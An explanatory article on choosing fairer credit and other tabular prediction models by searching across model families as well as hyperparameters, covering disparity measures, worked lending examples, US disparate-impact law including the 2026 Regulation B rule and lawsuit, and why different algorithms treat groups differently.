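# Searching across model families, as well as hyperparameters, for fairer predictions

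## What are model families, hyperparameters and fairness measures?

Fairness-aware model selection means choosing among trained prediction models by how they treat different groups of people, as well as by how well they predict. It matters most where an organisation makes many similar decisions from tables of data, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. Lenders estimate who will repay, banks screen new accounts for fraud, and public agencies decide whom to inspect or help. Such organisations usually choose one kind of learning algorithm early and then concentrate on adjusting its settings. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a study of US mortgage data, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) call a search for fairer models within one kind of algorithm "vertical", and they propose a "horizontal" search that compares different kinds. Plainer names for these are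 within-family search and across-family search.

### From a score to a decision

Most prediction models produce a score, often an estimate of the probability of some outcome, and a separate rule turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) write the prediction as Ŷ = 1 when R > t and Ŷ = 0 otherwise, where R is the score and t is a threshold. Suppose a lender predicts repayment and uses a threshold of 0.5. An applicant with an estimated 0.62 chance of repaying gets the loan. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.7, the same applicant is refused, even though the model and the score haven't changed.

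The default threshold in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, is 0.5, which may not suit a particular use. Scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* gives the example of a doctor looking for tumours, who would accept a much lower threshold because missing a cancer is far worse than ordering a further test. In an insurance example on the same page, the best threshold is near 0.02. Changing the threshold of one trained model therefore produces different decision rules, each with its own error rates in each group, so comparing two models at badly matched thresholds can mislead.

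### Seven model families

A model family is a kind of learning algorithm with its own form of prediction rule.

Logistic regression gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability p. The sum is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). An extra thousand dollars of income thus shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every applicant, unless the developer adds terms that let the effect vary.

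Naive Bayes estimates how each input varies among past repayers and, separately, among past defaulters, then uses Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability that a new applicant will repay. It assumes that the inputs are independent of each other within each outcome. This is seldom true of inputs like income and loan size, but Samad and colleagues note that the method often performs well anyway.

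Nearest neighbours finds the k past cases most similar to the new one and predicts the majority outcome among them. The result depends heavily on how the developer measures similarity. In a table with many columns, few past cases are close to any new case.

A decision tree splits the training cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds a certain figure. At each step, the training algorithm selects the question that best separates the outcomes. A new applicant's answers lead to a final branch, and the score is the share of past borrowers on that branch who repaid. Small changes in the data can produce a very different tree.

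A random forest grows many trees, each on a random resample of the training data and with a random selection of inputs to split on. It then averages their scores or takes a majority vote, which removes much of the instability of a single tree.

Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but builds them one after another. Each new tree is usually small and fits the errors of the earlier trees. The score comes from the sum of all the trees' contributions.

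A neural network passes the inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it. The last layer gives the probability. Training changes all the weights together, in many small steps that reduce the prediction error.

### What training learns and what the developer fixes

Training fills in the details of a prediction rule from data. A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer or an automatic search chooses before training starts.

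| Family | Training learns | Hyperparameters fix, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A weight for each input | Strength of the penalty on large weights |
| Naive Bayes | The distribution of each input within each outcome | Very little; some smoothing of the estimates |
| Nearest neighbours | Almost nothing; it stores the training cases | k and the measure of similarity |
| Decision tree | The questions and their cut-off values | Maximum depth, minimum cases per branch |
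| Random forest | The questions in every tree | Number of trees, inputs on offer at each split |
| Gradient-boosted trees | The questions and corrections in each successive tree | Number and depth of trees, weight given to each |
| Neural network | The weights in every layer | Number and width of layers, size of training steps |

A configuration is one model family with one full set of hyperparameter values. Researchers can train only configurations, not a family as such. For example, Samad and colleagues ran nearest neighbours with k = 5 and logistic regression with no penalty, but other settings of the same two families could have treated the groups differently.

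### Three measures of disparity

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. Suppose also that the lender knows who would repay, including among the applicants it turns down, though real lenders rarely know this. The positive label is "will repay", and a model called Model 1 approves the applicants it gives that label.

| Model 1 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
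| Would repay, approved | 432 | 210 |
| Would repay, refused | 48 | 70 |
| Would default, approved | 48 | 30 |
| Would default, refused | 72 | 90 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 |

The selection-rate gap compares the shares of each group that receive the favourable decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

Model 1 approves 480 of 600 applicants in group A, or 80%, and 240 of 400 in group B, or 60%. The gap is 20 percentage points. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference as the typical measure of disparate impact in US credit, housing and employment. Some writers prefer the ratio of the two rates, here 0.75, because discussions of US law often refer to an "80 percent rule".

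The true-positive-rate gap looks only at people who would in fact repay, writing Y = 1 for actual repayment:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

The model approves 432 of the 480 repayers in group A (90%) and 210 of the 280 in group B (75%), a gap of 15 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues called a gap of zero "equal opportunity" because they reasoned that people who pay back their loans should have an equal chance of getting one.

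False positives are the people who receive the positive label wrongly. The third measure divides the lower group's false-positive rate by the higher group's:

min(FPR of A, FPR of B) / max(FPR of A, FPR of B), where FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) within the group

Model 1 approves 48 of 120 future defaulters in group A (40%) and 30 of 120 in group B (25%), so the ratio of the rates is 25/40, or 0.625. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, so a higher ratio is better, unlike the two gaps, for which lower is better.

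This last measure comes mainly from fraud detection, where "positive" means "flagged as fraud" and a false positive is an honest customer who cannot open an account. *Turning the Tables* (2022), which provides datasets for testing such systems, uses the ratio for that reason. If the loan example follows the same convention, with "will default" as the positive label, the false positives are the repayers whom the lender refuses: 48 of 480 in group A (10%) and 70 of 280 in group B (25%). The ratio falls to 0.40, and group B now has the higher rate, although the lender's decisions are the same. Any false-positive rate should therefore be reported with the definition of "positive". A textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, *Classification*, warns that this inversion often causes confusion.

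### How a developer chooses among trained models

A flexible model, such as a deep decision tree, can reproduce almost every outcome in its training data and still predict new ones badly. Developers therefore fit each configuration on a training set, compare the fitted models on a separate validation set, and evaluate the chosen model once on a test set they have not yet used. The test set is necessary because the best validation result is usually partly due to luck. Thresholds need the same care, and scikit-learn's documentation warns against tuning one on the data used to train the model. Adding fairness to the comparison takes little extra computation, because disparity is calculated from the same validation predictions as accuracy.

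We can compare Model 2 with Model 1 on the same validation set of 1,000 applicants. In group A, Model 2 approves 408 of the 480 repayers and 36 of the 120 defaulters. In group B, it approves 224 of the 280 repayers and 36 of the 120 defaulters.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of correct predictions) | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Selection-rate gap | 20 points | 9 points |
| True-positive-rate gap | 15 points | 5 points |
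| False-positive-rate ratio ("will repay" as positive) | 0.625 | 1.00 |

Ordinary selection ranks the candidates by accuracy and keeps Model 1. Its accuracy advantage is four applicants in a thousand, well within the sampling error of about 1.3 points on each accuracy figure. By choosing it, the lender accepts a selection-rate gap more than twice as large, probably without noticing, since nobody computed the gap. Hays and colleagues describe an alternative in which the developer first sets the accuracy that the business needs, then takes the model with the lowest disparity among those that reach it. With a floor of 79.5%, that rule picks Model 2.

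Model multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but make different predictions. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, count the choice of model family among its sources, along with the choice of inputs, the sample of training cases and the random numbers that start the training. Multiplicity can affect groups because the same number of errors can fall on different people. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, illustrate this with two models that are both 80% accurate, only one of which has a large gap between the selection rates of men and women. They connect such pairs to the "less discriminatory alternative" of US law, a practice that meets the same business need with less disparate impact.

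In a theoretical analysis, *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that if a developer ignores fairness and picks at random from a set of models with nearly equal accuracy, the chosen model is much less fair than the fairest one in the set. However, their set contains every possible assignment of yes and no to the records that keeps accuracy within the tolerance, and they acknowledge that ordinary training might never reach some of those assignments. The result is therefore better read as an upper limit on what a search could gain than as a forecast.

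Many candidate models can be compared on a scatter plot, with performance on one axis and fairness on the other. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other candidate beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. If the objectives are accuracy and the selection-rate gap, Models 1 and 2 both lie on the frontier. A Model 3 with 79% accuracy and a gap of 12 points would not, because Model 2 is better on both. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, plotted 10,000 configurations of five learning algorithms on each of three datasets and found a wide spread in fairness at every level of performance. The frontier narrows the choice, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

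Accuracy can also be the wrong measure of performance. *FairGBM* (2022) points out that when about one application in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that flags nobody is 99% accurate. *Turning the Tables* instead sets the threshold so that the model flags 5% of honest applicants, then measures the share of fraud it catches.

### Why "fairer" needs a named measure

Model 2 looks fairer than Model 1 on all three measures above but less fair on precision, the share of approved applicants who repay. Model 1's precision is 90.0% in group A and 87.5% in group B, a gap of 2.5 points. Model 2's is 91.9% and 86.2%, a gap of 5.7 points.

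The cause is the difference in base rates, meaning the share p of each group that would repay: 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B. Writing TPR for the true-positive rate, two identities hold within each group:

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Suppose a model has equal error rates in both groups, with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.30. The first identity gives selection rates that still differ by (0.85 − 0.30) × (0.8 − 0.7), or 5.5 percentage points. The second gives a precision of 91.9% in group A and 86.9% in group B. *Classification* proves more generally that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect classifier cannot equalise error rates together with either precision or selection rates.

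The conflict can be large in real credit data. The same chapter applies several rules to US credit scores from 2003 for about 174,000 people. Thresholds that gave every racial group the same acceptance rate left Black applicants with a false-positive rate more than three times that of Asian applicants.

The best fairness measure may depend on the decision being made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. Measuring fairness also requires choosing which groups to compare. *FairGBM* compares men and women on income data and age groups on bank fraud data, and a small gap between men and women is not evidence of a small gap between old and young people.

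## Why include the choice of family in a search for fairer models?

Models 1 and 2 above could both be random forests, or one could be a random forest and the other a logistic regression. The lender would have the same reason to prefer Model 2 either way. If a lender is willing to compare candidate models on disparity, it has no obvious reason to take them all from one family.

### The argument for pooling candidates

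The argument starts from model multiplicity, which means that different models can be equally accurate. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), a law-review article, illustrates this with a model that gets one of ten people wrong. Ten different models fit that description, one for each person who could be the mistake. With two mistakes there would be 45, and a real lender makes mistakes about thousands of people. The article concludes from this that a less discriminatory algorithm "almost always" exists when a model has a disparate impact.

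Ordinary training may still miss that algorithm, but the article describes searches that succeeded. In one, researchers varied part of the modelling process for a criminal risk tool and found models whose accuracy was within 1% of the original's and whose racial disparity in selection rates was more than 10% lower. In another, the online lender Upstart agreed to an independent monitor, who found several models that performed comparably and had less disparate impact on Black borrowers.

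Developers who select on accuracy alone are unlikely to find fairer models. Black, Koepke and colleagues picture model development as a tree, where each decision leads down one branch and leaves the others unexplored. A developer who settles on a model family early rules out a large part of the tree before anyone has measured disparity in the models there.

The last step is a small piece of mathematics. Let D(m) be the true disparity of model m, meaning its disparity among all the people the lender will apply it to, and let A(m) be its true accuracy. Let a be the accuracy floor, and let C(f) be the set of candidates that the lender trains from family f. The lowest disparity available inside that family is

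d(f) = min { D(m) : m in C(f) and A(m) ≥ a }

If the lender pools the candidates from families 1 to K, the lowest disparity available is

d(pool) = min { d(1), …, d(K) } ≤ d(f) for every family f

Adding model families to a search cannot make the best candidate worse, as long as the lender keeps all its original candidates. This doesn't establish how large the improvement will be, and there is none if the best candidate is in the original family. A lender limited to 100 training runs cannot keep all 100 original candidates if it uses some of those runs on other families. If it splits the runs evenly over five families, each gets only 20, and the best of those 100 models may be worse than the best of 100 from a single well-chosen family.

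A more serious problem is that lenders see only a measured disparity, which is D(m) plus an error that depends on which people are in the validation set. Suppose the best logistic regression has a true selection-rate gap of 8 points and a measured gap of 8. The pool adds a boosted-tree model with a true gap of 10 and a measured gap of 6. The pooled search picks the trees, and the lender ends up with a true gap of 10 instead of 8. An error of 4 points is plausible, because the standard error of the gap is about 3 points with the 1,000 applicants of the earlier example.

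Adding candidate models never raises the lowest measured disparity, and often lowers it even if the new models are no fairer than the old ones. A low disparity on the validation set is therefore poor evidence that adding families helped. This selection effect is the reason to check the chosen model on a test set.

### A cheap first step for lenders with few resources

Existing methods for finding less discriminatory algorithms mostly search within one model family, and Samad and colleagues worry that the computing power and expertise these methods require will put many organisations off. As a more modest alternative, they suggest comparing families on disparity, since developers often already try several when looking for the most accurate one. In their mortgage study, they trained five families, with one configuration each, and found large differences between them on some measures.

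They suggest this across-family search as a "minimum viable" search for a lender that can't do more, and as a first step before tuning for one that can. They also want the lender to record which models it considered and why it preferred one, in terms a compliance officer without technical training can follow. Four of the five authors work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a non-profit. The Alliance presented the method in a webinar, *Introducing a Relational Framework for Less Discriminatory Alternative Search* (2025), soon after a presidential order against federal enforcement of disparate-impact law, and recommended it for settings with limited technical capacity.

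As a minimum search, the proposal needs little compute, since it takes a handful of training runs where thorough tuning may take thousands. It is riskier as a first step, because a developer may drop the families that do badly in the first round. Suppose boosted trees have a gap of 12 points at their default settings and logistic regression has a gap of 9, but tuning would reduce these to 5 and 8. A developer who tunes only logistic regression, the first-round winner, finishes at 8 instead of 5. The inequality above supports tuning every family and pooling the results, but not screening families on one configuration each.

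### The duty to search in US law

Much of the interest in these searches comes from US civil-rights law, which forbids two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is, roughly, intentional discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court first set out the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case.

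A disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) note in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that lending cases have rarely reached this last step. Courts have therefore given little guidance on how hard anyone must look for an alternative.

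On the usual reading, the plaintiff has to find the alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues think this makes little sense for algorithms. A rejected applicant lacks the data and computing resources to build a rival model, while the developer has both and is already comparing candidate models. Algorithms are also easier to compare than most business practices, because the developer can measure both performance and disparity. They therefore argue that a defendant who wants to justify a model should have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model, and that regulators should require such searches directly.

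What counts as reasonable would depend on the cost, good practice in the industry and the severity of the disparity. Some appeals-court decisions from the 1970s support holding defendants accountable for available alternatives, but the article acknowledges that no court had yet considered the duty it proposes. That duty would cover the choice of model family just as it would cover the choice of inputs, since both are choices made in building a model.

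Comparing finished models may also be legally safer. Methods that build fairness into training often need each applicant's race or sex, and legal scholars disagree about when using this information amounts to disparate treatment. A lender comparing finished models uses it only to test them, which Black, Koepke and colleagues believe should not raise the same concern.

The federal position on credit changed in 2026. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had written that robust testing of lending models should include searches for less discriminatory algorithms. On 22 April 2026 it issued a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), the rule removed references to the "effects test",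 another name for disparate-impact liability, and added a statement that the Act does not provide for such liability.

On 27 May, four organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over its final rule on Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists its fellow plaintiffs as Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. Both companies are fair-lending consultancies, so they have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to search for fairer models. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the plaintiffs' main claims are that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the Bureau's authority, and that the Bureau skipped required procedures. They also argue that the acting director's appointment makes the rule invalid. The rule takes effect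 on 21 July 2026, according to Compliance Alliance's *Fair Lending Groups Sue CFPB Over ECOA Final Rule*, and the plaintiffs wanted the court to block it before then.

Unless a court sets the rule aside, Regulation B no longer gives lenders a reason to search, but other reasons remain. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, point out that the rule does not settle what the Act itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the Act to cover disparate impact. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in 2015. State regulators can make demands too. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, cite a 2024 New York circular to insurers among official instructions to look for alternatives.

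### What lenders say they do

*The Fair Lending Model* draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations. Every participant at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team. Many said their firm would look for a less discriminatory algorithm if a model failed its disparity tests, but the searches were usually narrow. Most described "drop-one" analysis, in which the developer removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity falls. A former regulator said such changes were generally "as far as companies go".

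A few firms do much more, training thousands of candidates with different design choices and taking the fairest one within a performance tolerance of 1% to 2%. An engineer at one of these firms described searching "the entire design space" within a fixed budget, and mentioned swapping inputs, engineering new ones and tuning hyperparameters. The paper does not report anyone changing the model family, although the engineer's phrase could include it.

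The division of labour inside lenders may help to explain this. At many firms, the people who build models are not allowed to see data on race or sex, and some cannot see the results of disparity tests either. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. The compliance team can measure disparity but receives only a finished model, when changing the model family would mean starting again. One institution gives its modellers an automatic estimate of disparity but limits how often they can run it. A lawyer there feared that running it 150 times would amount to using demographic data indirectly. A search over several families and many settings needs many such runs.

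Strict performance requirements also shrink the pool. Some firms accept no loss in performance, so they set the floor a at the performance of their best model. A candidate from another family then has to match or beat that model before anyone considers its disparity. One vendor had heard modellers call a difference of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful (AUC measures how well a model's scores rank positive cases above negative ones). Another vendor asked why lenders that let a model degrade by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would not accept a similar loss to reduce disparity.

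Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed no one from smaller institutions, the lenders Samad and colleagues had in mind for a minimum search. Their interviews also predate the new rule. Participants said that regulators' examinations motivated their work far more than the threat of lawsuits, and one lawyer said the firm wouldn't do the review without the legal risk. Searches may therefore become rarer even if the courts continue to read the Act as before.

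### Can any search be thorough enough?

A lender might object that there are always more model families and settings to try. Laufer and colleagues make this objection precise by proving that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists at a given level of performance is NP-complete, even for someone with full knowledge of the population. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. However, they also provide an efficient method for getting close to the lowest possible disparity. They think that a lender who misses a better model is more likely to have lacked information than computing power.

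They also show that a crude search can reduce disparity. Using census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, they retrained the same configuration many times on random resamples of the data and, from up to 100 versions, chose the one with the lowest disparity on separate evaluation data. On test data, its selection-rate gap between groups was smaller than the average version's by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 points for logistic regression and about 1 point for random forests. The logistic regression lost some predictive performance, while the forest gained a little. They found no significant reduction on the much smaller German Credit dataset. Because these searches only retrained models within one family, their results are a baseline that any search across families ought to beat.

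Another limit concerns what any model could achieve. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness to the lender as U = TPR − λ × FPR, where both rates are for the whole population and λ is the weight on false positives. Let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, n₊ and n₋ the numbers of people who would repay and default, and BR₁ and BR₂ the two base rates. For a fixed set of people, an alternative with no selection-rate gap and at least the same utility exists exactly when the original model's utility is no higher than

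U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ n₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

In the earlier example, with λ = 1, this gives 1 − (600/760) × 0.1, or about 0.92. Model 1 has a utility of 0.52, so the bound allows a model with no gap to do equally well. However, the calculation assumes that decisions can be made knowing who will repay, which no real model family can do. A lender therefore can't defend the gap as arithmetically unavoidable, but the calculation doesn't show that the lender could have found the better model.

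The statistical limit bears most on the choice of family. A lender has to choose a model before the outcomes are known, while a plaintiff can look for an alternative afterwards. When a lender retrains one configuration many times, the results are independent draws from the same distribution, so it is sensible to choose the version with the lowest disparity on evaluation data. Laufer and colleagues warn that comparisons are harder when the models come from different classes. A more flexible family may predict new cases badly, and its measured disparity may also vary more from one sample to the next. They add that no model class is "right" in advance, so a plaintiff could fairly ask whether a more complex one would have reduced disparity, and courts would have to decide case by case. A lender should therefore demand better evidence from an across-family comparison rather than avoid the comparison,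 since staying with one family also needs a reason.

Narrowing the selection-rate gap can also leave borrowers worse off. Suppose a new model approves 10 more repayers and 20 more defaulters in group B. The gap shrinks by 7.5 points, while the true-positive rate rises by 10/760 and the false-positive rate by 20/240. A lender that loses little on defaults (λ = 0.1) gains slightly. For borrowers who suffer as much from default as they gain from a good loan (λ = 1), utility falls by 0.07. Laufer and colleagues prove that such cases exist and recommend adding consumer welfare as a second requirement. If a model improves utility at two values of λ, it does so at every value between them, so the lender needs only a plausible range for λ. Any search based on selection rates carries this risk, but with a larger pool, a careless search has more chances to select such a model.

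### Proof inside a simple family

There is also a case for searching one simple family completely. Gillis and colleagues do this for linear models, such as logistic regression with a fixed threshold. If m₀ is the lender's current model, FNR the share of repayers it refuses and ε a small tolerance, their method solves this problem:

minimise D(m) over all linear models m, subject to FNR(m) ≤ FNR(m₀) + ε and FPR(m) ≤ FPR(m₀) + ε

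The optimization limits both error rates because a lender loses interest when it refuses someone who would repay and loses the loan when it approves someone who defaults. The solver reports the best model found so far and a lower bound on the disparity of any linear model. When that model's disparity equals the bound, the lender has proof that no linear model has a lower disparity on that dataset. A random search over many families can't provide such a proof, however long it runs.

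Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits across three datasets, two baseline families and three lending scenarios. They measured disparity as the gap in false-negative rates, which is the same size as the gap in true-positive rates. In every audit, they found a linear model with lower disparity on the audit data, and in 14 of them the solver proved within its one-hour limit that it had found the best one. For a logistic regression on credit data from the scoring company FICO, the gap between applicants with thin and fuller credit files fell from 13.9% to 3.3%.

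On test data, disparity still fell in 15 of the 18 audits, but the limits on error rates held much less well. In all 12 audits on the FICO and German Credit data, the alternative had a higher false-positive rate on test data than the model it would replace. In one German Credit case the rate rose from 34.4% to 62.3%, which no lender would accept as meeting the same business need. The German Credit audits used only about 200 records for the search, so exact optimisation was partly fitting noise, and a proof about so small a dataset does not establish the same result for future applicants.

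The proof also applies only within the model family. Gillis and colleagues state that a better non-linear model may exist when no linear one does, and that searches over other classes could extend the finding. Their own audits searched across families only for linear alternatives to random forests. On the FICO and income data, they found linear models with less disparity and no worse error rates on the audit data. On German Credit, no linear model matched the forest without some tolerance. A fairer alternative can thus come from a simpler family than the model in use, and a lender can add the exact linear solution to the pool of candidates.

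### Families a lender cannot use

Some model families may be unavailable for reasons other than accuracy. Lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, and their risk staff have to approve a model before use. Samad and colleagues observe that many people still prefer logistic regression to less transparent methods because they can see how it works. A lender can't use a boosted-tree model with a slightly smaller gap if it can't explain the model's refusals or get the model approved.

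This narrows the pool, but the inequality holds for whatever set of families the lender can use. Logistic regression, small decision trees and other readable models still give it several to compare. A lender could also train an excluded family purely for comparison. If that family's disparity is much lower on fresh data, the lender has learned how much its preference for transparency harms the disadvantaged group, and can decide whether better explanation tools would be worth paying for.

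## Why would two families trained on the same data treat groups differently?

Every model family makes assumptions about how inputs relate to outcomes, and those assumptions can fit one group better than another. Families also differ in how heavily they smooth over small groups and how readily they combine several inputs. Changing the family can therefore change who gets a loan, but part of the disparity comes from the data and remains with any family.

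### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's prediction error into three parts. Imagine that a lender could collect many training sets of the same size from the same population and run the same algorithm on each. The resulting models would give any one applicant a range of scores, with some average. There is also an optimal score for that applicant, which is the true repayment rate among everyone with the same inputs. If we measure error as the squared difference between score and outcome, the average error in group g is

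error(g) = N(g) + B(g) + V(g)

N is noise, the error of the optimal score itself, which arises because people with identical inputs have different outcomes. B is bias, the squared distance between the average score and the optimal one. (This is a statistical term and has nothing to do with prejudice.) V is variance, the scatter of the individual models' scores around their average. The gap in error between two groups is then

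| (N(A) − N(B)) + (B(A) − B(B)) + (V(A) − V(B)) |

The three differences can add up or partly cancel.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) attributes bias to the set of rules that the developer allows the algorithm to choose from, variance to the randomness of the training sample, and noise to the data. Changing the model family can alter bias and variance, but reducing noise requires better inputs or more reliable records of the outcome.

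Chen and colleagues extend the formula to yes-no decisions, including false-positive and false-negative rates. It therefore covers the true-positive-rate gap, but not the selection-rate gap, which doesn't depend on who would repay. The yes-no version also needs weights, because variance lowers the error for an applicant whom most of the models misjudge. A model that disagrees with the majority gets that applicant right.

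Nobody knows the optimal score, so bias and noise are hard to measure directly. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing two models on the same data, since the noise cancels and the difference in bias remains. The noise cancels exactly for squared error but only approximately for yes-no errors, because their weight on noise depends on how often each model makes the optimal decision.

### The shapes a family can represent

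A made-up example shows how large a difference in bias can be. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and the lender has one yes-or-no input, x. Half of each group has x = 1. In group A, 90% of applicants with x = 1 repay, compared with 20% of those with x = 0. In group B, these rates are reversed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 360 of 400 repay | 20 of 100 repay |
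| x = 0 | 80 of 400 repay | 90 of 100 repay |

The developer fits a logistic regression to x and to group membership g, which is 1 for group B:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x + c·g

The model uses a single weight b for both groups, and group A has four times as many applicants, so b mostly reflects group A's pattern. The fitted score is 0.76 for everyone with x = 1 and 0.34 for everyone with x = 0. (The weight c is zero because 55% of each group repays.) At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves the applicants with x = 1, which is the right decision for group A but the wrong one for group B.

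A two-level decision tree splits on x and then splits each branch on group. It gives each of the four cells its own score, so the lender approves people in A with x = 1 and people in B with x = 0.

| | Logistic regression | Two-level tree |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, group A | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| True-positive rate, group B | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Selection rate, each group | 0.50 | 0.50 |

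With plenty of data, variance is negligible. Noise, measured as squared error, is 0.125 for both groups and both models. The whole difference comes from bias, since the logistic regression has a bias of 0.02 in group A and 0.31 in group B, while the tree has zero bias in both.

Two common checks would not reveal the problem. The selection-rate gap is zero for both models, and the logistic regression's average score is correct in each group, at 0.55. The average is correct because logistic regression without a penalty has what scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* calls the balance property: over the training data, the average score equals the share of positive cases. The same holds within each group because the model includes a column for group.

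Tuning the penalty doesn't help either. A stronger penalty shrinks b and pulls the two scores towards 0.55, but no decision changes until the lower score reaches 0.5. From then on the lender approves everyone, so the true-positive-rate gap falls from 64 points to zero and accuracy falls to 0.55. Searching over penalty strength within this family therefore produces either a model with a 64-point gap or one that approves every applicant.

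The developer could keep logistic regression and add an interaction term, d·x·g, that lets the effect of x differ by group. The fitted slope is then about +3.6 in group A and −3.6 in group B, and the decisions match the tree's. The tree had the advantage that it could fit the interaction without anyone specifying it.

Both solutions use group membership, which may be unlawful. Blattner and Nelson (2021) observe in *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of US mortgage lending, that credit scoring models are typically not allowed to use protected characteristics as inputs. The example is also extreme, since few real inputs count so strongly for one group and against another.

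Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, describe a milder form of the problem in medicine. Developers of clinical models often add a column for each sex or age group, which gives each group its own starting level but keeps the slope for every other input the same across groups. In one test, adding age and sex to a logistic regression that screened 1,152 patients for sleep apnea reduced overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. But training error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Those increases mean only about three more women and one more man were misclassified, so the stronger evidence is that similar losses appeared across six clinical datasets and three model families.

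Suriyakumar and colleagues consider two remedies, either including interactions for every group or training a separate model for each. Both need enough data from the smallest group. On one heart dataset, separate models removed every significant loss the researchers had found, but on another dataset, error rose by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30.

Model families can differ in bias even without a group column. Chen and colleagues point out that a linear model can approximate a curved relationship well only over a limited range. Suppose extra income improves repayment steeply up to $40,000 and hardly at all above that. If most of group A earns more than $40,000 and most of group B earns less, a single slope fitted mainly to A will understate how much income matters in B. Boosted trees can fit the change in slope using income alone. This is probably a more common source of differences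 between families than reversed slopes, and a lender could lawfully act on it.

A more flexible model may still look worse on a different definition of fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports an experiment on US income data from one California district. A second model, called an inspector, predicted each person's group from how much each input had contributed to the first model's prediction. The inspector's success measured how differently the first model treated the groups. Decision trees one or two levels deep were the most equal by this measure, and unequal treatment rose with complexity before levelling off. The two-level tree in the example above is highly unequal by this measure because it equalises the true-positive rates by using x in opposite ways for A and B.

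### Smoothing that removes small groups

Hyperparameters that prevent overfitting can take away a flexible family's advantage. Suppose the developer requires at least 150 applicants in each final branch of the tree. Splitting either the x = 1 or the x = 0 branch by group would create a branch with only 100 people from group B, so the algorithm can't make either split. The tree stops after splitting on x and gives everyone the same scores as the logistic regression, 0.76 and 0.34, so the true-positive rates return to 0.82 and 0.18. The minimum would not have affected group B if it had 400 applicants instead of 200.

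Random forests can have the same problem. *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (2022), which presents a tool for finding hyperparameters that affect fairness, found that the minimum number of cases per branch was one of the settings that distinguished fairer forests from less fair ones. Its explanation is that underprivileged groups tend to have fewer records, so when each branch must hold many cases, the majority outcome there tends to be the privileged group's. The other important setting was the number of inputs available at each split.

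Penalties work in a similar way. A penalised logistic regression minimises

total prediction loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

An interaction term that gives group B its own slope reduces the prediction loss only for B's applicants, so the benefit grows with their number. The penalty on that term doesn't depend on how many people it helps. The same λ therefore pulls a small group's slope closer to the shared one than it would a large group's. Chen and colleagues warn that penalties can increase the bias for one group, and that preventing overfitting, the usual reason for adding them, doesn't ensure fairness.

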